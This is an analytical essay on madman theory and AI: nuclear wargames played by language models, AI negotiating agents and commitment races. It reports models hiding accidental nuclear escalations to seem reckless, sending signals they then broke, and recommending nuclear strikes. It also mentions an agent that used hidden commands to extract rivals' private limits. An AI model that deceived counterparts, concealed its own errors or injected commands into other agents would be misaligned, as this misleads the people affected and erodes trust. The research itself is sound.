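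The surprise did not depend on seeming mad. In a game that GPT-5.2 was losing to Claude, it wrote that it would certainly lose unless it used nuclear weapons, and that it would have no later turn in which to recover. Powell's formula shows how a rational player can become much more dangerous when defeat is final. If giving way in the dispute over the prize meant a loss of 40 for A instead of nothing, A's resolve would rise from 9.1 per cent to 50/110, or 45 per cent.

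### How much of the madman was in the script

Payne based Alpha and Beta loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and Premier Beta closely resembles Khrushchev. The instructions describe him as "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic" and as someone whose behaviour keeps adversaries guessing. Whoever plays Alpha receives an intelligence report that describes Beta's leader as erratic, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk.

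When a model playing Beta wrote about the value of being unpredictable, it was partly following its instructions. In that role, Gemini described its own style as "intuitive with bravado", the exact phrase the instructions use for Premier Beta's decision-making. Claude, playing Beta against another copy of itself, similarly wrote that its unpredictable reputation would keep the other side guessing about a moderate opening move.

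Payne replies that each model played both countries in the same distinctive style. The instructions can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 also played Beta and hardly ever wrote about unpredictability as a strategy. But his count of how often each model did so combines its turns as Alpha and Beta, so some of the gap between Gemini's 29 per cent and Claude's 14 per cent could come from how many turns each played as Beta.

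Gemini also didn't have to do the hardest part of a madman strategy, which is convincing the opponent that you might do anything. Before the game begins, Premier Beta's opponent reads in the script that he is erratic. Nixon had to convince Moscow himself, and Moscow barely noticed.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, 46 times in all. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted models to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude showed a consistent bias towards escalation.

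Some models reasoned that they could benefit from an accident because it could make them look mad. Gemini wrote that one of its accidents had probably convinced its opponent that it was more willing to take risks than it really was, and that it would use this "madman" perception to secure its gains. Even GPT-5.2 wrote after an accident that it now had a "madman window", because its opponent might believe it would escalate unpredictably.

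If a model can pass off an accident as recklessness, it has a reason not to correct it. Kennedy and Khrushchev benefited because they could tell each other what they had and hadn't meant to do. However, the models could only have sent a message saying that an escalation was an accident, which a deliberate attacker could also have sent. Payne didn't test whether an opponent would have believed such a message.

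These accidents differ from the risk in a threat that leaves something to chance, because the opponent saw only an aggressive move and did not know that chance had played any part. An accident also may not have been bad for the side that had it, since a higher action normally wins territory.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticizes the rule for a different reason. Accidents could make an action more extreme but never less, and Payne included the results in his totals for each model. Actions reached 1,000, all-out nuclear war, three times in the tournament. Gemini chose that level once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 in one game and 950 (a final warning before an all-out strike) in another, and accidents raised both to 1,000.

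From 950, any accident leads to all-out war, so GPT-5.2 ran a 5 to 15 per cent risk of it by going that high. From 725, only a three-step jump leads to all-out war, so the risk was between 1.7 and 5 per cent if jumps of one, two and three steps are equally likely. Payne explains in the text that accidents caused both cases of all-out war, but his table still shows GPT-5.2 reaching it in 14 per cent of its games and Claude in none. He also writes that GPT-5.2 proved willing to go that far, which its choices don't support.

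The post makes a similar point about the study's best-known result, that 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear use. One strike by either side is enough for a game to count. Even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in no more than 11 per cent of its actions.

### Why threats seldom made opponents back down

Payne counted 285 conditional threats, in which one side said what it would do if the other did something. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases, or 27 per cent. After actions at the nuclear level, opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. After a tactical strike or worse, the figure was 18 per cent according to the main text and 14 per cent (4 cases out of 28) according to an appendix. More often, the opponent held its position or escalated.

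Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. To tell whether the threats helped, had no effect or made things worse, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, and compare that with how often they did so after a threat.

The rules also gave a threatened model little reason to give way. In the dispute over the prize, B can stay safe by leaving the prize alone. In Payne's game, a model that de-escalated while its opponent kept its escalation high lost territory, and the opponent could press further on the next turn. The two sides could not sign a settlement to end the game. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and the scenarios discouraged such choices. In one scenario, models were told that backing down would set off a cascade of defections by allies. In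 another, they were told that defeat would mean the imprisonment or execution of their country's leaders.

Carrying out a threat also did not necessarily ruin the side that made it. Mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Every game had a winner, so this never happened. A side that launched alone opened a huge gap in the scores and could win, so the problem madman theory is meant to solve hardly arises under these rules. The models may still have treated nuclear war as ruinous, since their instructions described it in catastrophic terms and only one of them deliberately chose it.

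It is also unclear whether opponents saw a signal before the action it accompanied. One of Payne's appendices says that they had to decide whether to trust the signal before they saw the action. Another says that neither side saw the other's signal until the following turn, when it appeared next to the action. If the second description is right, a false signal could damage a model's reputation but could not mislead its opponent about the action it accompanied.

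*Age of LLM* (2026) uses a similar game, in which pairs of models fight a war without seeing everything the other side is doing. The researchers first described their results as a failure of deterrence, but they withdrew that description because launches in the game were secret, so the losing side had no warning to respond to.

### Did being unpredictable cost Gemini its games?

If Gemini had been exactly as good as its opponents, it would still have won four or fewer of its twelve games about 19 per cent of the time. Claude's eight wins are equally compatible with luck. Payne would have needed about 70 games from a model to have a good chance of telling whether it wins a third of its games or half.

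Gemini's poor record also comes entirely from its games against Claude, which it lost 5–1. Against GPT-5.2, the most reliable of the three models, it won three and lost three. In games with a deadline, Gemini won three of eight, slightly better than Claude's two of six.

Gemini's erratic signals may not have caused its poor results, even if it really was the weakest player. It was also the worst at forecasting what its opponents would do, with an average error of 149 points, compared with 85 for Claude. It twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack. A model that misjudges its opponents will lose games however reliable its own signals are. A good reputation did not guarantee success either, since GPT-5.2's signals were the most credible in the games without a deadline, and it lost all of them.

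The theory does suggest how unreliability might have hurt Gemini. If A keeps its word half the time, its threats are still more than enough to deter B in the dispute over the prize, but B has less reason to give way because A may break its promise not to go further. Gemini went further than it had signalled on 24 per cent of its turns. If that were the chance of disaster after B had given way, giving way would be worth −24 to B. It would be worth −3 against an opponent that broke such promises only 3 per cent of the time, as Claude did at low stakes.

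B would still give way to the erratic opponent, because trying to take the prize would be worth −45. But in Payne's game a threatened model could also escalate, and escalating looks more attractive when giving way brings so little safety. Opponents de-escalated after one of Claude's twelve turns of nuclear use and one of Gemini's nine. That is evidence against this explanation, which would lead one to expect opponents to back down more readily for Claude.

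Gemini, which played the madman, made only 10 of the 285 conditional threats, too few to support a firm conclusion. GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude made 34.

The game mostly rewarded hiding one's next move, because one side's gain in territory was the other's loss and both moved at once, much as in matching pennies. The two most successful styles, Claude's escalation at high stakes and GPT-5.2's escalation close to a deadline, depended on doing more than the opponent expected. Both were vulnerable to an opponent that learned the pattern. Claude's opponents could see its habit in the record they were shown every turn, and a better opponent would have anticipated it.

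In the study, this model lost more often than it won while playing erratically, but that does not show that erratic play makes a side more likely to lose. A proper test would use the same model on both sides, tell one copy to act as it signals and the other to depart from its signals at random, and repeat the same scenario many times. It would also need rules under which a side could be safe after giving way and would suffer for carrying out its threat.

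### Deadlines, goals and menus

The games with a deadline used different scenarios from the games without one. One scenario with a deadline told each side that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another said that "all options must be considered" because the enemy meant to overthrow the government. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these descriptions as much as to the time limit. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

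*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) isolated the effect of a known deadline. The researchers had four models, including GPT-5, play a repeated game in which each side chose whether to attack or keep cooperating. When they told the models how many rounds there would be and changed nothing else, every game they observed ended in conflict. The logic of the chain-store paradox predicts this, and the result makes it more likely that the deadlines mattered in Payne's games too.

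No one seems to have published a rerun of Payne's game with newer models. The closest study is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), a small experiment by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI players ran two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute. They set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

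League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives of a game rather than from the models. They ran each version only a few times. They also point out that, unlike Payne, they assigned no goals and allowed a free choice of moves, and they can't say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

In an earlier article, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) looked for the cause of escalation in the models' training data. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat. Governments also overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and express their doubts in private, where models can't read them. On this account, a model that talks like Schelling is repeating some of the best-known writing on the subject. The two explanations are compatible,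 since a model may have learned many arguments for escalation but use them only when it has something to win in a game.

When models describe their own moves, someone has to decide what the moves achieve. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a language model making these rulings can escalate the conflict. He argues that nobody should use such games to inform policy without a safety case that others can audit.

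Other simulations have ended less dramatically than Payne's, whose rules always produced a winner. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and decisive victories were rare. The most common results were stalemates, pauses, and bargaining under heavy damage.

### Whether the styles last

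Payne expected newer versions to replace the three models he tested quickly, and a model's style in one test may not carry over to its successors. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and asked each question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on questions about escalation. It gave the same answer all five times to 72 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also chose both no escalation (58 per cent of its answers) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model.

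Giving the same answer five times is different from carrying out an announced action, and this was a different version of Gemini, but the result does not support the idea that Gemini models are erratic by nature. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test of newer models, found similar differences between models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was much more willing to launch a strike that would kill Iranian civilians than one that would kill the same number of Americans. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

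The role a model is given also affects its choices. Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of answers threatened or used nuclear weapons when the model was advising North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. This is a further reason to suspect that Premier Beta's description shaped how the models played him. Language can also affect a model's choices. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a game in which launching was always the winning move and carried no risk, yet some models recommended it far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

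AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects that such research studies a situation that won't arise, because no political leader would hand over a launch decision or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he, like Jensen and colleagues, is more concerned about models that help write the assessments and options leaders see.

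For that purpose, unintended randomness may matter more than the kind Gemini wrote about. Across all eight models, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. If it did so in one run out of five, a government that asked once would have a 20 per cent chance of getting the nuclear recommendation, and neither the government nor its opponent could know the answer beforehand. Most of these recommendations were for threats, since no model chose nuclear use in as many as 2 per cent of its answers.

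## Stubborn and erratic agents in ordinary negotiation

A buyer and a seller who fail to agree usually lose only the deal, so a threat to walk away is much easier to believe than a threat of disaster. Companies already let software bargain for them. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, mention that in 2022 Walmart began using an automated system from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one.

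### Sending a delegate who won't concede

In "An Essay on Bargaining", the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked why a bargainer ever makes the final concession. Two people haggling over a price usually have a range of prices that both would accept rather than lose the deal. Each would take the price in that range that is worst for him if he had to, and each knows this about the other, so they can't settle on a price by logic alone. One of them concedes because he thinks the other won't.

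A negotiator who can't concede has the advantage, even over a cleverer opponent. Schelling remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a man who really is. But a principal can send the obstinate man instead, or a delegate who has no power to concede. Union officials may stir up their members before wage talks, so that they would lose their own positions if they accepted less than $2. American diplomats may be bound by a law that Congress won't meet in time to change. Like the house buyer with his $5,000 bet, these negotiators are telling the truth when they say they can't go any further, which usually makes the claim easier to prove.

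A principal may be able to make an AI agent stubborn with one sentence of instructions. Suppose agents meet in pairs to divide $10. Two flexible agents split the money evenly. A stubborn agent always demands $7, and a flexible one gives way and keeps $3. Two stubborn agents never agree.

| | Against a flexible agent | Against a stubborn agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A flexible agent gets** | 5 | 3 |
| **A stubborn agent gets** | 7 | 0 |

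Let q be the share of agents that are stubborn:

1. A stubborn agent averages 7(1 − q).
2. A flexible agent averages 5(1 − q) + 3q, which is 5 − 2q.
3. The two averages are equal when 7 − 7q = 5 − 2q, so q = 0.4.

A principal gains by using a stubborn agent as long as fewer than 40 per cent of opponents are stubborn. At 40 per cent the advantage disappears and everyone averages 4.2, compared with 5 if all the agents were flexible. The 0.8 difference comes from the 16 per cent of meetings (0.4 × 0.4) in which two stubborn agents lose the whole 10 between them.

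Larger demands increase the loss. If stubborn agents demanded 9 instead of 7, stubbornness would be the better strategy until 80 per cent of agents were stubborn, and the average payoff would then be 1.8. Flexible agents would get so little by giving way that their principals would have less reason to stay flexible.

The example assumes that a flexible agent recognizes a stubborn one. In Abreu and Gul's model, by contrast, opponents can only suspect that someone is obstinate. Schelling imagined a society in which one cult treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs to the cult, only its members can make final offers. Their advantage depends on outsiders being unable to join. But anyone can tell an AI agent not to concede, so little would stop the share of stubborn agents from rising to 40 per cent.

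Language models have often been flexible by default. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people tended to look for fair exchanges, while models made generous offers that the other side was likely to accept. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled at about $230,000, the midpoint of the range that both sides could accept. Two OpenAI models tended towards $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, even when they were the seller. If 95 per cent of agents were flexible, a stubborn agent would get an average payoff of 6.65 and a flexible one 4.9, so flexible agents would have a strong incentive to become stubborn.

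Schelling noticed that bargainers can sometimes break a deadlock by adding another issue. A company that won't pay the wage a union has demanded can offer fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure. Two stubborn agents might likewise settle a dispute over price by changing the delivery date or the guarantee. But if each agent knows the other could settle this way, it has less reason to believe that the other's demand is final.

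### How people respond to changing moods

A stubborn delegate is easy to predict, whereas an erratic one may gain by making the other side uneasy. Sinaceur, Adam and colleagues (2013), in *The advantages of being unpredictable*, ran three experiments on whether people concede more to a negotiator whose emotions keep changing:

- Business students negotiated a joint venture face to face. One student in each pair followed a script with fixed proposals and showed either constant anger or a mixture of anger and happiness.
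- Undergraduates sold mobile phones by computer to a buyer whom the researchers secretly controlled. Over five rounds of offers, the buyer's messages were always angry, always happy, or alternately angry and happy.
- Participants read about a negotiator who was either angry throughout or alternated between anger and disappointment.

In all three experiments, people conceded more to the negotiator with changing emotions than to the consistently angry one. They also felt less in control of the outcome, which statistically explained the extra concessions. Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations*, which describes the phone experiment, adds that consistent anger won more than consistent happiness. Marwan Sinaceur said in INSEAD Knowledge's *Madness and the Delicate Art of Exercising Power in Negotiating* that starting happy and turning angry worked better than the reverse.

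This is some of the best evidence that erratic behaviour can win concessions, but it supports only a mild version of madman theory. The negotiators changed their mood but not their proposals, so nobody had to believe that they would do something ruinous. In the phone experiment, the mood changed every round, and a seller who spotted the pattern could have predicted the next message exactly. The changes themselves may have unsettled people, rather than any real difficulty in predicting them. The sellers also had little time to learn, since there were only five rounds.

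Rice Business's *Unpredictable Negotiating Behavior Predictably Leads To More Concessions* cautions that the tactic may work better in short dealings than in long ones. The tactic is also unlikely to move someone who already has an attractive offer elsewhere. In the example of dividing 10, an agent with an outside offer of 4 would turn down 3 however uneasy it felt.

### When the anger is an act

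An angry negotiator can win concessions because others infer that he is tough and has strict limits, according to research that Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) review. They add that anger can provoke retaliation. If the other side thinks he is acting, it has no reason to draw that inference about his toughness and limits. Stéphane Côté, Ivona Hideg and Gerben Van Kleef tested this with students selling a used car, who watched a video of an actor playing the buyer. The offer was always the same. Sellers demanded less when the actor had made himself angry by remembering something that had infuriated him. When he only put on an angry face, they distrusted him and demanded more than from a neutral buyer.

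In *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, Jang and Bottom studied how feigning anger affects the person who does it. They note that 85 per cent of the studies in an earlier review of anger in negotiation used actors or computer programs to express it, and only 6 per cent tied participants' pay directly to the outcome. In their own experiment, 66 pairs negotiated over a software package for cash. They told some buyers to express anger and others to stay neutral, and offered them a bonus for doing so convincingly.

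Buyers told to be angry won no more than neutral ones. Two pairs failed to agree, and both had a buyer told to be angry, though this would happen by chance about a third of the time. In a second stage, sellers privately chose how much to spend on doing the work well. Sellers who thought the buyer had been angrier thought less kindly of the buyer, and those who thought less kindly of the buyer tended to spend less on the work. Telling buyers to be angry had no clear effect on sellers' spending, perhaps because many buyers didn't manage to seem angry.

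*Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports a similar result from four studies. Feigned anger brought little immediate benefit and a lasting disadvantage, because it provoked real anger and reduced trust on both sides. But Van Kleef and De Dreu (2010) found in one experiment that people demanded less from a partner who had been angry in an earlier negotiation than from one who had shown no emotion. A reputation for anger may therefore make later demands more effective while making the other side less willing to do good work. This unwillingness matters most when the quality of the work is hard to check.

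Many people also dislike feigning anger. In another of Jang and Bottom's studies, students chose between imaginary negotiations with different results and messages. Their choices implied that sending an angry message was as bad as losing about 26,800 points, although the negotiation was worth at most 15,000. A principal who wants to feign anger can avoid this unpleasantness by having an AI agent send the messages.

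### Warm and dominant agents in a tournament

The largest of these experiments with AI agents is a competition led by researchers at MIT. Vaccaro and colleagues had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and faced every other agent, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

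A second model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and pursuit of one's own interests). Warm agents reached agreement significantly more often but claimed less value per deal. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another, warm agents reached enough extra agreements to earn more overall. Dominant agents claimed more value per deal, but their deals created less value in total, and they were not significantly more likely to reach agreement.

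The agent with the best combined results reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations. Its instructions made it analyse its own aims, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it began. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 99th for value created and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were. It therefore did very well without seeming stubborn or erratic.

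People chose their own agents' instructions, so warm agents may also have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully people had prepared them. The competition also didn't compare steady agents with erratic ones. Its results do suggest that failed deals belong in the calculation about stubborn agents, along with the gains from successful ones.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) summarizes other studies with mixed results. In one study, tactics such as pretending to be desperate raised a model's payoff by 20 per cent. In a multi-party study, GPT-4 reached far fewer deals when some agents were greedy or adversarial. Feigned desperation fits Schelling's remark that weakness is often strength in bargaining, since a desperate agent may have nothing left to concede.

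### Why angry AI buyers got so little

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) tested displays of emotion directly. Five models bargained against copies of themselves over 350 real products. The researchers gave the buyer and the seller one of five emotions each, or none, and tried every combination. In half of the negotiations they set the buyer's budget below the seller's cost, so agents that followed their instructions could reach a deal in at most 50 per cent of cases.

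The last column of the table multiplies the first two, to give a rough average that counts a failed negotiation as no discount.

| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Discount when there was a deal | Discount averaged over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
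| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast per round for angry buyers as for buyers with no assigned emotion. But 87 per cent of the angry buyers' negotiations ended with the buyer rejecting the offer, so the concessions rarely led to a deal.

A madman strategy works only if the pretender accepts once the other side gives way. When the researchers told these buyers to be angry, the anger affected their decisions as well as what they said, and they behaved like customers too angry to buy anything. The fuller instructions for anger included resisting "aggressive discount requests", which makes more sense for a seller than for a buyer. But when the researchers gave the models only the name of the emotion, angry buyers still agreed in well under 1 per cent of cases.

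A designer could avoid the problem by having one program decide on prices and a language model write the messages. *Anchor-and-Resume* proposes this arrangement for freight contracts, though not for feigning anger. An agent built this way could sound angry in every message and still accept any offer above a fixed limit.

All five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old when the study appeared, and even buyers with no assigned emotion closed only about a third of the possible deals. Newer models reach agreement much more reliably. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents each completed 1,800 negotiations with a simulated counterpart that sometimes made noisy offers or played hardball. The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals, but differed in how much they gained and how well they judged the counterpart. A newer model might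 therefore be better at acting angry without walking away from a good offer.

### Testing copies of an agent

Someone who fakes anger in a single negotiation gives the other side one chance to judge whether it is real, while a company that uses the same AI agent for thousands of deals provides far more evidence. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, argue that an AI agent can maintain an assigned personality more steadily than a person and start each negotiation unaffected by the last. They recommend using these traits to run cleaner experiments, but an opponent can exploit them too.

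Suppose that an agent flies into a rage and threatens to walk out unless it gets 7 of the 10. An opponent who holds out for an even split gets 5 if the agent is bluffing and nothing if it leaves. Giving way brings 3, so the opponent should give way only if the chance of a walkout is above 40 per cent. (The figure is the same as before because the stakes are the same: a gain of 2 if the other side yields and a loss of 3 if it doesn't.)

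Now suppose the opponent learns of ten earlier deals in which the agent raged, the other side held out, and the agent signed anyway. If the agent really walked out 40 per cent of the time, the chance of ten such results in a row would be only 0.6 per cent, so the opponent can safely hold out.

In the dispute over the prize worth ten, a 9.1 per cent chance of disaster is enough to deter B, so ten harmless outbursts would be much less reassuring. If each outburst carried that risk, all ten would still pass without disaster about 39 per cent of the time. Feigned madness is therefore easier to expose in ordinary bargaining, where an opponent gives way only if a walkout is quite likely.

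An opponent with access to copies of the agent can test whether it is truly stubborn. Suppose the opponent thinks the agent is equally likely to be truly stubborn or to be a pretender that yields in 30 per cent of negotiations. If it runs trial negotiations with ten copies of a pretender, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one yields. If all ten hold firm, the chance that the agent is truly stubborn rises from 50 to 97 per cent. A principal with a truly stubborn agent should therefore welcome the test.

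An opponent can also use copies to find the tactics that work best. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a buyer practise against the models that would be selling to it. They gave the buyer random sequences of seven emotions, kept those that worked best, and combined and altered them to make new ones. The resulting buyers saved more money and closed more deals than buyers with one fixed emotion or no emotional instructions.

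This is evidence that changing emotions can work on AI agents as well as on people. But the other buyers had no chance to practise, so some of the gain may have come from the search rather than the changing emotions. Long and colleagues also argue that an opponent can easily learn and counter a fixed emotional pattern. The sellers in their experiment had no emotional instructions and did not practise against the buyer.

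A copy of the model isn't necessarily a copy of the agent, because the principal's private instructions can matter more than the model. In *Deal Me Maybe*, changing the buyer's emotion from happiness to anger cut the share of deals from 29 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Someone who tested the same model without those instructions would learn little about how the agent would behave. The principal can also change the instructions after a run of deals, which makes the agent's record less useful.

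Secrecy protects an agent that is only pretending to be stubborn, but it also stops a stubborn agent from building a reputation. Schelling noted that a negotiator can stake his reputation on a demand only if others will learn both what he demanded and what he got. A company whose agent handles thousands of public deals has the same reason to stand firm as the chain store that still has many rivals to face.

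An opponent can sometimes get the agent to reveal its position. The entry that claimed the most value in the MIT competition used hidden commands to make other agents disclose what they might offer, then asked "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever they proposed something worse. Its counterparts reported some of the lowest satisfaction in the competition. The entry with the best combined results had safeguards against such commands. Some sellers in *LLM Rationalis?* disclosed their lowest acceptable price early, despite instructions to keep it secret.

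Learning the truth about a counterpart helps an opponent only if it acts on what it learns. *TERMS-Bench* includes a test in which the researchers tell an agent what kind of counterpart it is facing, to see how much of its lost profit comes from misjudging others and how much from bargaining badly. An agent that concedes too readily could discover that its counterpart's rage is feigned and still accept 3.

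### Where random choices help

Some parts of a deal are almost purely competitive, and there a mixed strategy can protect an agent even if opponents have studied thousands of copies of it. Suppose a supplier gains 2 by delivering less than the contract requires if nobody checks, and loses 8 if the buyer finds out. If the buyer checks one delivery in five at random, cheating brings the supplier 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0 on average. If the buyer checks slightly more often, the supplier loses on average by cheating. As in matching pennies, the buyer can announce the rate but not which deliveries it will check.

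In *On Being Unpredictable and Winning*, De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied a contest in which an attacker and a defender each start with 10 points and secretly decide how many to spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes whatever the defender has left. Either side does badly if the other can foresee its choice. Across nine experiments with 650 people, attackers varied their spending from round to round more than defenders did.

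Variable behaviour may still be predictable. Someone who alternates between spending nothing and spending everything varies as much as possible, but an opponent soon learns what comes next. *The Paradox of Unpredictability* found that people's sequences become more predictable when they try to be unpredictable. People also tend to alternate too much when they try to produce random sequences. A buyer's AI agent can avoid this by using a random-number generator to choose which deliveries to check, rather than letting the language model decide, because copies of the model might reveal how it chooses.

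Too much randomness still does harm in a contest like this. De Dreu and colleagues found that attackers became unpredictable because they wanted to win at any cost rather than make money, and that this left both sides poorer. Random checks don't have that drawback, because an honest supplier loses nothing by them. But if the buyer also decided at random whether to pay the agreed price, even an honest supplier would have less reason to sign.

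## Dangers when AI agents make such threats, and safer alternatives

In most of the examples so far, one side makes a threat and the other responds. AI agents could let both sides make binding threats easily and often, and the combined danger can be much greater than either side intended.

### When both sides commit

In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel wins only if the other driver can still swerve. *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 forum post by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the resulting race to commit first among agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a believable threat when resisting would be worse, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore gains by committing itself before it takes account of what the other has done. If both do this, they can end up committed to incompatible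 demands.

Neither side has to be greedy. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours on a computer. A can use all 100, B can use only 60, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Two well-known rules for a fair division give different answers:

- **The Nash bargaining solution** makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. That product is largest at 50 × 50, so each side gets 50 hours.
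- **The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution** gives each side the same fraction of the most it could use. A gets 62.5 of its 100 hours and B gets 37.5 of its 60, which is 62.5 per cent for each.

If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, their claims add up to 112.5 hours, and each sees the other as the bully.

People seldom bind themselves so firmly. Kokotajlo thought an AI system could bind itself more easily, by altering its own code, and could more easily convince others that it had. He wasn't certain this was a big problem.

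In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gave the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of something. Neither can check the other's instructions until later. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a counterpart that expected this could demand as much as it liked, so each has a reason to leave the clause out. Letting the AIs read each other's code may not help because, as the group's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out, it could make aggressive commitments more credible as well as cooperative ones.

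A common reply is that a sensible agent would make fair demands and refuse unfair ones just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. If B thinks 50 hours is fair and A demands 62.5, B would accept slightly less than 80 per cent of the time (50/62.5), so A would average slightly under 50 hours.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), objects that this works only if A adjusts its demand to B's policy. A may refuse to adjust for the same reason B does, to avoid exploitation. The policy still limits the damage, because the two now reach a deal nearly 80 per cent of the time instead of never. But they still fail in about one case in five, which is far too often if failure means war.

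DiGiovanni expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are too confident. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed a solution in April 2025. Within a week its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the method might stop a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

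When both sides make threats that leave something to chance, the risks combine. Suppose each side has started a process with a 12 per cent chance of disaster, and neither gives way. If the processes are independent, both end harmlessly with probability 0.88 × 0.88, or 77.4 per cent, so the joint risk is 22.6 per cent. That is about two and a half times the 9.1 per cent that either side in the dispute over the prize would accept even to be sure of winning. If ten agents in the same confrontation each started such an independent process, the joint risk would be 72 per cent.

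### How small risks accumulate

If each confrontation carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 confrontations is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The combined risk is the same if 100 principals have one confrontation each, although each principal sees only its own 1 per cent risk.

A threat that looks worthwhile in a single dispute can be alarming when an agent makes it routinely. In an earlier example, the chance of disaster was 12 per cent if the opponent tried to take the prize and 1 per cent, through accident, if it didn't. One opponent in five was stubborn enough to try. The threat was worth 4.72 to A on average, but it carried a 3.2 per cent chance of disaster per dispute (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12). By the 22nd dispute, disaster is more likely than not to have happened. Yet there is a 72 per cent chance that the first ten disputes pass without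 one, so a principal that judges its agent by results will probably see a run of successes first.

The threat may still be worth making, because the average of 4.72 already counts a disaster as −100. But the principal has to be sure that −100 covers everything it would lose, including future business. With these figures, A does better to make no threat if it would lose more than about 248 in a disaster.

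Governments have few nuclear crises, whereas an AI agent might handle thousands of disputes. Suppose a principal will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of disaster over 1,000 disputes. To deter B, the risk of disaster if B makes an attempt still has to be at least 9.1 per cent. Even with no accidents, the total risk would stay within the principal's limit only if opponents defied the threat in no more than about one dispute in 9,000.

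### Speed and shared models

People have less time to notice a problem when AI agents act quickly. A hundred confrontations take an hour and 40 minutes at one a minute, but more than three months at one a day, when the principal can stop at the first sign of trouble.

Armed forces already use AI to speed up decisions that people still make. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a report that the American system Maven took minutes to give commanders in the war against Iran information that used to take hours or days.

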